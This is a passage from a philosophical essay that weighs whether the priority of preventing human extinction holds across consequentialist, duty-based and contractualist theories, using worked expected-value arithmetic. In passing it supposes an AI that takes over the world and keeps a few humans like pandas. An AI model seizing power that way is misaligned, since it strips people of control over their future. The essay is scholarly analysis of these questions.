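# Is the priority of existential risk robust across moral theories under moral uncertainty?

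## What does the claim of agreement across moral theories say?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of what it could have become. Many philosophers who write about such risks hold that the case for reducing them does not rest on any one moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the wellbeing they produce, will want to prevent extinction. These philosophers claim that a Kantian, who thinks in terms of duties, will want to prevent it too, as will an Aristotelian, who thinks in terms of good character, and a conservative who believes that each generation holds civilization in trust for the next. If they are right, people can work on reducing existential risks without first settling which moral theory is correct.

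The claim bears on how people divide money and political attention. For example, some people want governments to concentrate on the chance that future AI systems destroy or disempower humanity, while others want them to deal first with the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination or sexual deepfakes. If every moral theory gave existential safety absolute precedence, every theory would reject the second group's position. But if the theories agree only that extinction would be bad, very little follows about who should get the next million dollars.

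### The basic terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will survive but permanently and drastically lose its potential to develop well. An engineered pandemic that might leave no survivors is an existential risk, and so is a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast on his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

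Extinction is a narrower idea than existential catastrophe. Humanity goes extinct when nobody is left to carry it on, for example because an asteroid impact killed everyone. Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly, to include descendants who have changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens*. An existential catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for example, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine an AI that takes over the world, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves a few humans much as people now conserve giant pandas.

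Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, "flawed realization" (humanity develops mature technology but wastes nearly all of the value it could have created), and later ruin after a good start. Extinction and stagnation can be described without moral judgment, but a flawed realization is by definition a future that falls far short of what it could have been. People can therefore easily agree that a flawed realization is bad while disagreeing about which futures count as one. This makes extinction the fairer test of whether moral theories agree, and most of the literature on agreement concentrates on it.

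Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral principles are true, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the case of Alice, who can spend £20 on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.7 that morality requires her to buy the nets. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory. On a demanding theory of charity, the nets are far more choiceworthy than the meal, while on a permissive theory the two may be equally choiceworthy.

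Finally, an aim has lexical priority if even the smallest gain to it takes precedence over any gain to other aims. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A hospital that gave emergency patients lexical priority would never treat a sprained ankle while further effort could help an emergency patient even slightly. The alternative is partial weighting, which gives an aim finite weight, perhaps a very large one, so that a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

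### Where the claim comes from

Bostrom's main argument is consequentialist and rests on the enormous number of lives the future could hold. In a short later passage, he considers existential catastrophe from other moral perspectives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and infers that Adams would have a strong reason, other things being equal, to avoid ending it. He notes that a catastrophe would frustrate a great many strong preferences. He suggests that believers in democratic deliberation would favour prevention if most of the world's people would come to favour it on reflection. He mentions duties to hand on what earlier generations left, and that a God would probably be displeased if people destroyed his masterpiece. He also argues by analogy that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one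 no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

Bostrom concludes that many perspectives support reducing existential risk, but that how bad a catastrophe would be, and what priority its prevention should have, "may vary substantially among different moral theories." In a note he cites James Lenman, who argued that it is largely a matter of indifference when humanity ends, so long as it is not too soon. In his closing summary, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk is a "dominant priority" in many theories that add up value across people, and a "very important concern" in many others. Later writers have tended to remember the broad support and the "dominant priority," but not the differences between theories.

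Bostrom is equally cautious about the paper's best-known rule, maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the rule gives existential safety lexical priority, since nothing else affects the choice. But Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb, and only to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He says it is not "a principle of absolute validity" because there are clearly other moral ends.

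MacAskill and Assadi show what can go wrong when someone follows the rule without that reservation. Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse civilization, worth 5% less at every future time. Maxipok favours the government. To see the mistake, they split the impact of an action *x*, measured against a baseline *b* in which one does nothing useful, into two parts:

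overall impact = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Set K<sub>b</sub> at 100 and ignore all other risks. The government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 through greater safety and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 through a worse future, for a net loss of 4. Someone can therefore fully share Bostrom's concern for the long run and still reject the government. Bostrom's partial answer is that the concept of existential risk works best when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. That is a claim about how the future will go, and it cannot be derived from a moral theory.

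Ord's version is broader, and he built it for a different audience. He has said that the older argument, which multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by an astronomical number of future people, always struck him as a bit like a trick, and that people from the humanities find it actively alarming. He wanted to show that the case is sturdier than that. So *The Precipice* offers five separate foundations, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ethics of existential risk* lists as follows:

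- **The present.** A catastrophe would kill or ruin the people alive when it struck.
- **The future.** It would destroy everything that humanity could still become. Ord says that this reason moves him most.
- **The past.** It would break a partnership between generations, an idea he takes from Edmund Burke.
- **Civilizational virtue.** To neglect the risk shows a lack of patience and prudence in humanity as a whole.
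- **Cosmic significance.** Humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it and respond to moral reasons.

Ord says that if you find any one of the five convincing, you can see why you have reasons to care about not letting our future be destroyed. This claim is reasonable but modest, because a person can have reasons to care about existential risk and stronger reasons to do something else.

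The philosopher Theron Pummer makes the boldest statement of the claim in *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*. He argues that consequentialists, deontologists (who hold that duties and constraints matter as well as outcomes), virtue ethicists and even sophisticated egoists should all agree that it is very important to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that eliminates all intelligent life on Earth. When commenters took him to mean that this was the most important thing of all, he replied that he finds that view defensible but had not set out to defend it in the post. He had left open exactly how important it is compared with other things people could do.

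### Five claims of rising strength

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together claims that differ a great deal in strength. At least five are in circulation:

1. Extinction would be bad.
2. Causing extinction would be wrong.
3. People have some duty to prevent extinction.
4. Preventing extinction outranks most other aims.
5. Preventing extinction has lexical priority over other aims.

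Each stronger claim on the list needs a new argument. Extinction by a gamma-ray burst would be bad without anyone having done wrong. Nearly everyone fulfils the duty not to cause extinction without spending any money. A duty to help prevent it might resemble the duty to give to charity, which most people think they can meet with part of their income. An aim that outranks most others can still give way to a large enough gain in something else.

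Bostrom's arguments from other outlooks support different claims. The argument from frustrated preferences shows that extinction would be bad, and the analogy with genocide shows that causing it would be wrong. Adams's shared project and the inheritance from earlier generations give people some reason or duty to prevent it. As Bostrom states them, none of these arguments shows that prevention outranks most other aims. For that, he relies on the theories that add up value. None of these authors defends lexical priority across all moral theories. Bostrom comes closest in a line that MacAskill and Assadi quote from an earlier paper, where he tells risk-neutral utilitarians that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

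The two ends of the list can value the same programme very differently. Suppose Ana and Ben sit on a committee that can fund one of two programmes. The first would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. The second would certainly save 1,000 people. Ana thinks extinction would be bad because it would kill the eight billion people now alive. She values the first programme at 80 lives in expectation, so she votes for the second. Ben also counts the future people who would never live, and accepts Bostrom's most conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> of them. He values the first programme at 100 million lives in expectation, so he votes for it.

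Ana thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, that causing it would be monstrous, and that the committee ought to prevent it when the sacrifice is small enough. Ben agrees with all of this, yet they vote on opposite sides. Ben gives preventing extinction a very large but finite weight, rather than lexical priority. He would switch to saving the 1,000 if the first programme lowered the risk by less than one in ten trillion. In practice, so large a weight can look much like absolute priority, which may be why people so often mistake one for the other.

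Several writers sympathetic to the cause have noticed the gap between saying that reducing existential risk is good and saying that it is the most important thing to do. In *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), Leech points out that even someone who thinks only art makes life worth living has a reason to prevent extinction, because nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. The same argument works for almost any other good. Leech says this is interesting only if it makes reducing the risk the top priority. That requires two more premises, that extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and that people can do something about it. The argument also assumes that one should promote good things, so it addresses disagreement among consequentialists about what is good, but not their disagreement with everyone else. Leech adds that convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade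 themselves or others, and more of this literature should have included that warning.

Michael Aird, who shares Ord's priorities, makes a similar point against him in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* (2021). Ord had written that it makes "not much practical difference" whether one sees any value in bringing future people into existence, since most threats of extinction also threaten an irrevocable collapse that would harm later generations. Aird replies that the stakes would be far smaller if there were no such value. Reducing existential risk would still be worth something, but it might be a lower priority than more predictable aims, such as improving the lives of animals in the near term. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, likewise observes that people who are confident that survival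 is good still need to know how good, because the answer may determine how much weight to give extinction risk against other priorities.

### Why agreement matters under moral uncertainty

Agreement across moral theories helps someone who does not know which theory is true, and in one kind of case it is enough to decide what to do. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who must choose between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare has value and no worse if it doesn't, so decision theorists say that it dominates the foie gras. Jane can therefore choose it without working out how confident she is in either view or how much is at stake.

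If preventing extinction came first on every plausible theory, a government would be in Jane's position. It would not even need a view on whether moral uncertainty should affect decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think it should not, since what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever they believe about them. On that view the government should still put preventing extinction first, because the true theory would be among those that do.

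But Jane gives up nothing by making her choice. If she would enjoy the foie gras more, the dominance would disappear, because she would lose something if animals do not matter. Decisions about existential risk are nearly always like this second case. Money spent on preventing extinction cannot also go to malaria nets, or to people whom AI systems are harming today. If all theories agree that reducing the risk is good, it follows that spending money on it is better than wasting the money, but not that it is better than buying nets.

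When the theories disagree about the ranking, the choice depends on the method of weighing them, even if a person's credence in each theory stays the same. Suppose that a third committee member, Clara, has a credence of 0.6 in Ana's view and 0.4 in Ben's. If she follows the theory she finds most probable, or picks the option most likely to be right, she votes to save the 1,000 people. If she instead maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she averages the value of each option across the theories, weighted by her credence in each. Reducing the risk then scores about 40 million lives against 1,000, so she votes for that. A bargain between supporters of the two views might divide the money.

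Her calculation was also easier than most because Ana and Ben both count lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which someone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To average the two, that person must know whether four extra deaths matter more or less under utilitarianism than one forbidden killing does under the other theory. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and some think it has no solution.

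Pummer's post contains two arguments, and only the first is about agreement. The first is that all minimally plausible theories give strong reasons to reduce existential risk. The second is that even someone only 1% sure that the wellbeing of possible future people matters could arguably conclude that reducing the risk is the most important thing in the world, because there could be so many of those people. The second conclusion is much stronger, but it relies on the enormous number of people who matter on one theory to outweigh everything else, so the argument would work just as well if extinction did not matter on any other theory.

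## How strongly do consequentialist theories favour preventing extinction?

Consequentialist theories judge an act by how good its outcome is. Two consequentialists can agree on every fact about a pandemic or a rogue AI and still disagree by a factor of more than a million about the value of preventing human extinction. Most of the disagreement stems from whether they count it as a loss when people who could have lived never do. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so a happy life that never begins is a loss, just as a happy life cut short is.

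### The argument from future people

The best-known case for this way of thinking is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite. Most people are right if only deaths count. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds only another 80 million. Parfit's reason was that survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent the rest of civilization's history. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If that whole possible history were a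 single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second.

Bostrom turns this into arithmetic. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the Earth can support one billion people for one billion years. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life.
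2. If each life lasts 100 years, that is 10<sup>16</sup> lives.
3. Extinction would forfeit all of them, so lowering its probability saves, in expectation, the corresponding fraction of 10<sup>16</sup> lives.
4. One millionth of one percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, and 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives.

This is his conservative estimate, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he puts the lower bound at 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. Give that figure only a 1% chance of being right, and cut the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The cut is still worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives in expectation. (Bostrom's text says 10<sup>20</sup>, apparently a slip that understates his own case.)

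Bostrom says one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He adds that if someone did save a billion people, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. Someone who accepted this and wanted to fund work against AI discrimination would have to defend it mainly by its effects on the far future.

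### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a *person-affecting* view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction is then bad because it kills the people alive at the time. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation.

A programme that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, but other uses of money can compete with that. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life. Saving 80 million lives with bed nets would then cost $400 billion, if that many people could be saved at that price. So the programme would save more present lives per dollar than bed nets only if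 it cost less than $400 billion. Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point would save 80 present people in expectation, as many as $400,000 worth of bed nets. On the total view, the same cut would be worth $500 billion.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the interests of present people alone justify spending far more on prevention than governments do now. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the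 chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a saved life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. At that figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount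 rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the argument is the estimated 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This judgement is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. On their most cautious valuation, the package's benefits to living Americans fall below its costs if the true cut is less than about 0.08 points. On their preferred valuation, the cut could be much smaller and those benefits would still exceed the costs.

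A package that passes a government's cost-benefit test may still not be the best use of money. Cutting the risk of an event that would kill five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, the package would cost $80,000 per life saved, or $16,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 points, compared with $5,000 for bed nets. Someone who cares equally about all present people could therefore want governments to fund the whole package and still give their next donation to a malaria charity. Parts of the package may save lives at a much lower cost than the average. Shulman and Thornley allocate at most $10 billion of the total to AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk they start from.

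They consider their argument's moderation a strength. They say the argument from future people "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should cut pensions, medical care and the arts to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would tolerate for long. They also think their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other afterwards reduces it by only 0.25.

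Shulman and Thornley are probably right about diminishing returns, but "almost as much" still leaves a small shortfall. On the total view, that shortfall is a disaster if each millionth of a percentage point of risk is worth 100 million lives. The two views also differ on which catastrophes to prioritise. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Someone who counts only present lives will worry about the war itself, while a follower of Parfit will care more about the 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, and about underground refuges that could save only a few people but would let them start again.

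On one question, the person-affecting view can even favour running a risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive now would gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy whenever

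(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever the chance of killing everybody is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also counts 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, but Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this, the best launch date moves later, but not by much.

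Because waiting can make the technology safer, he does not conclude that everyone should launch at once. In his basic timing model, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. In many of his more complex models, the best course is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it. He sets aside the interests of possible future people and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

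Whether consequentialists should favour delaying superintelligence depends heavily on whether they count future people. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths. If only the eight billion people alive now count, and count equally, the delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also count, a reduction of one in 100 million is enough. So two consequentialists who both think extinction would be terrible can give opposite advice about superintelligence, the most discussed existential risk.

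### Critical levels and averages

Some theories count future people but do not simply add up their wellbeing. On a *critical-level* view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. If the threshold is 20, on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living, a future life at 60 adds 40. With 10<sup>16</sup> such lives at stake, extinction is nearly as bad as on the total view. But a life at 15 subtracts 5, even if the person is glad to be alive, and a future made up of such lives would be worse than extinction.

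On an *average* view, the value of an outcome depends on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average of 30. If future people average 60, survival raises the average for all of history to almost 60, so extinction would be a great loss. If they average 29, survival lowers it to about 29, so extinction would be slightly better. The number of future people also matters much less. A future of 10<sup>16</sup> people at 60 is hardly any better than a future of 10<sup>13</sup>, because in both cases they far outnumber the people who have already lived.

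The strength of both verdicts therefore depends on how good future lives will be. The total view also requires optimism, though less of it, because the good in those lives has to outweigh the bad. People with suffering-focused views doubt that it will. Mogensen points out that Parfit was cautious about this. In the last book published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

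### What later dangers do to the sum

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives also depends on the assumption that humanity, if it survives the present danger, will live out its billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks how much risk reduction is worth if later centuries are dangerous too.

He begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

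*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%, which is close to several well-known estimates for this century.

Now suppose we halve this century's risk, from 20% to 10%, and leave later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by ten percentage points. Getting through it brings the century itself, worth *v*, and an expected future worth 4*v*, so the gain is 0.1 × 5*v*, or half a century's worth of human life. If the risk had been 2% per century, halving it would have raised the chance of survival by only one point, but survival would have brought 50*v*, so the gain would have been the same. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, however high the risk was, so even removing it completely is worth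 no more than *v*.

If each century has a billion people and a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this century adds five billion lives in expectation. Reducing this century's risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) then saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with his original figure of 100 million.

Thorstad considers several assumptions that might restore the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. One is that each century will be better than the last. If value grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 50*v* when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5*v* when it is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are about 50,000*v* and 4.5*v*. Another assumption is that we could lower the risk in this and every future century at once. When the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56*v*, and a permanent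 90% cut is worth 45*v*. In each case, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is higher, whereas most people who think the risk is high argue that this makes reducing it more valuable.

The assumption that does help is that humanity is in what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

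| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* |

The 16*v*, for example, is a gain of two percentage points in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by an 80% chance of surviving the next and by the 999*v* that a safe future is worth. If the perils last for 20 centuries, humanity will probably die out in a later one whatever we do now. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for the person to put great effort into surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

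One reason to expect a short time of perils is that humanity may become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad thinks this idea lacks detail, and gives the example of political unity. A government that answers to 5% of the world's people would answer to only 20 times as many if all countries merged, and the argument needs a far larger increase. Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better argument, from economics. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while most of the feared risks come from new technology, and that the model assumes societies will spend their resources optimally.

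He sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage the risks, because it raises too many open questions for one paper. This is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap, since many people also expect the greatest danger to come from AI.

There is a further difficulty for Thorstad. He shows that the astronomical value depends on the time of perils, but someone who maximizes expected value does not have to believe in it, only to give it some credence. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and give the remaining 1% to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century. In the optimistic case, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth about 16,000*v*. One per cent of that is 160*v*, while the pessimistic case contributes 0.1*v*. The astronomical value has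 come back, but it now rests entirely on a scenario that you think almost certainly false. (Averaging across moral theories lets the total view dominate in much the same way.)

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad points out that the 10<sup>−8</sup> cut in existential risk whose value Bostrom estimates sounds tiny only because it refers to the risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must fall to about two in a million. Bostrom's estimate of what the cut would be worth can still be correct, but it doesn't show how hard the cut would be to make.

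Other dangers also reduce the value of preventing a pandemic, because a person saved from one may still die in a war. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. On the highest of their three estimates of that risk, each year of life saved would cost between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all sources and assumes that the money lowers biological risk only in this century. These changes raise the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

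The strength of the case also depends on how many people there will be. Bostrom and others ask how many the Earth or the galaxy could hold, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save, in expectation, at most 300 million future lives on top of 80 million present ones. The total view would value that reduction about five times as much as the person-affecting view, compared with more than a million times as much on Bostrom's figures. Wars and famines that kill far fewer people would also matter more by comparison, since they could noticeably reduce the number of people still to come.

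A fertility rate projected over many centuries deserves little trust, and the projection leaves out digital minds. Thorstad asks only that people take such forecasts seriously alongside the optimistic ones. But here as well, even a modest credence in an enormous population is enough to account for most of the expected population. His work leaves the total view's case for existential safety much less secure than Bostrom's calculation suggests, and makes it depend on how much weight we should give to unlikely but enormous futures.

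### Are futures either excellent or worthless?

Even if the future is astronomically valuable, preventing catastrophe may not be the only way to improve it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that treating it as the only way relies on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, with little in between, and nothing we do can move the outcome outside these clusters. If that were true, only the chance of ending up in the high-value cluster would matter.

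One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will drift towards the best one over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. If a hundred billion people were free, peaceful and wonderfully happy, few of us would swap that for a 0.1% chance of something still better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, so perhaps such a world is already close to the limit. But badness does not seem to have a similar limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so futures could still differ enormously in how terrible they are.

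The argument they find hardest to judge is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use. A civilization that used its resources in any ordinary way would then achieve only a tiny fraction of the value it could have. But different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, that groups who use resources well will then control half of them, and that the other half will produce nothing of value. Raising those groups' share from 50% to 51% is then worth as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points.

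This works only if the change lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think it could, because artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. They judge that this kind of lock-in of values or institutions is at least as likely this century as extinction. They explain how it could happen but don't estimate its probability, so the comparison is best taken as an informed guess. Their more basic point rests on weaker assumptions. Someone who is unsure whether futures are dichotomous will usually have a spread of expected outcomes, and will have reason to care about the ones in the middle.

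If they are right, people who care about the long run should also work on issues such as who holds power when general AI arrives and what legal rights digital minds will have. Existential safety would then not be the only priority, but there would still be little reason to prioritise people whom AI systems are harming now, unless helping them also shapes lasting institutions. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, states that reducing existential risk is no less valuable in absolute terms than before.

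Defenders of maxipok can reply that it is a heuristic, as Bostrom said from the start. Any rule of thumb will sometimes fail, so it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the much stronger principle that, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Defenders can give up that principle and rely on a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lasting mistakes would destroy over nine tenths of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok is also easier to agree on. The United States and China might both promise not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it.

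This is a good defence of maxipok as a working rule, but not of its lexical priority. People who follow a rule because it usually gives good results have no reason to follow it when they can see that it will not. The world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later century 5% worse is such a case.

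## Do duties and rights require preventing extinction?

Duty-based theories start from what people owe one another. On any such theory, someone who kills eight billion people wrongs each of them, regardless of how many people would have lived in the future. It is less clear whether extinction also wrongs the people who would never be born, or how much anyone owes to strangers whose risk of death they could lower by one part in a million. The strength of the duty to prevent extinction depends mostly on those two questions.

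### Who could object to extinction?

The most detailed duty-based work on extinction uses contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, you compare the burdens it would place on each person with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people.

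Scanlon allows people to raise only personal objections to a principle. Someone can reject a principle because it would leave her in pain, but not because it would leave less beauty in the world. People also cannot pool their objections. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* discusses Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a TV station and is getting painful shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left to run. No viewer's complaint about missing some football is nearly as strong as Jones's, so the station must free him, however many millions are watching.

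Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies this theory to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons for thinking it wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never come into existence.
2. Civilization, and rational life itself, would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. People would go through psychological trauma.

She rejects the first because she thinks we can only wrong people who exist at some time. If a principle permits a couple not to have a child and they don't have one, no child exists to be burdened by it. She adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

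The second reason fails because it is impersonal. The end of science and music might be a terrible loss, but under Scanlon's rules it counts only if someone can object that it is a loss to them. A living composer could object that nobody will ever hear her work, but she would then be appealing to her own distress, which is the fourth reason.

The third and fourth reasons are personal, so they count as grounds for rejecting a principle. Anyone could reject a principle that let a terrorist release a lethal virus, because the virus might kill them. They could also reject one that allowed killing everyone painlessly in their sleep, since the victims would still lose the rest of their lives. People who knew they were the last generation could also object to the despair this knowledge caused them.

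Suppose that everyone alive freely decides not to have children. Machines look after the last old people, and nobody feels that their life has lost its point. On Finneron-Burns's premises, this extinction wrongs nobody, although Bostrom would count it as the loss of at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. The example is far-fetched, because many people want children and would be miserable if humanity were ending. The causes of extinction that people actually worry about, such as a pandemic or a hostile AI, would kill billions of people against their will, so contractualists can readily condemn extinction of that kind.

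But they cannot easily agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is very much worse than a war that kills 99% of people. On Finneron-Burns's view, the larger war wrongs another 80 million people, each in the same way as the first 7.92 billion. The absence of future generations adds to the wrong only through the distress of people who see it coming.

### Can people who never exist have a complaint?

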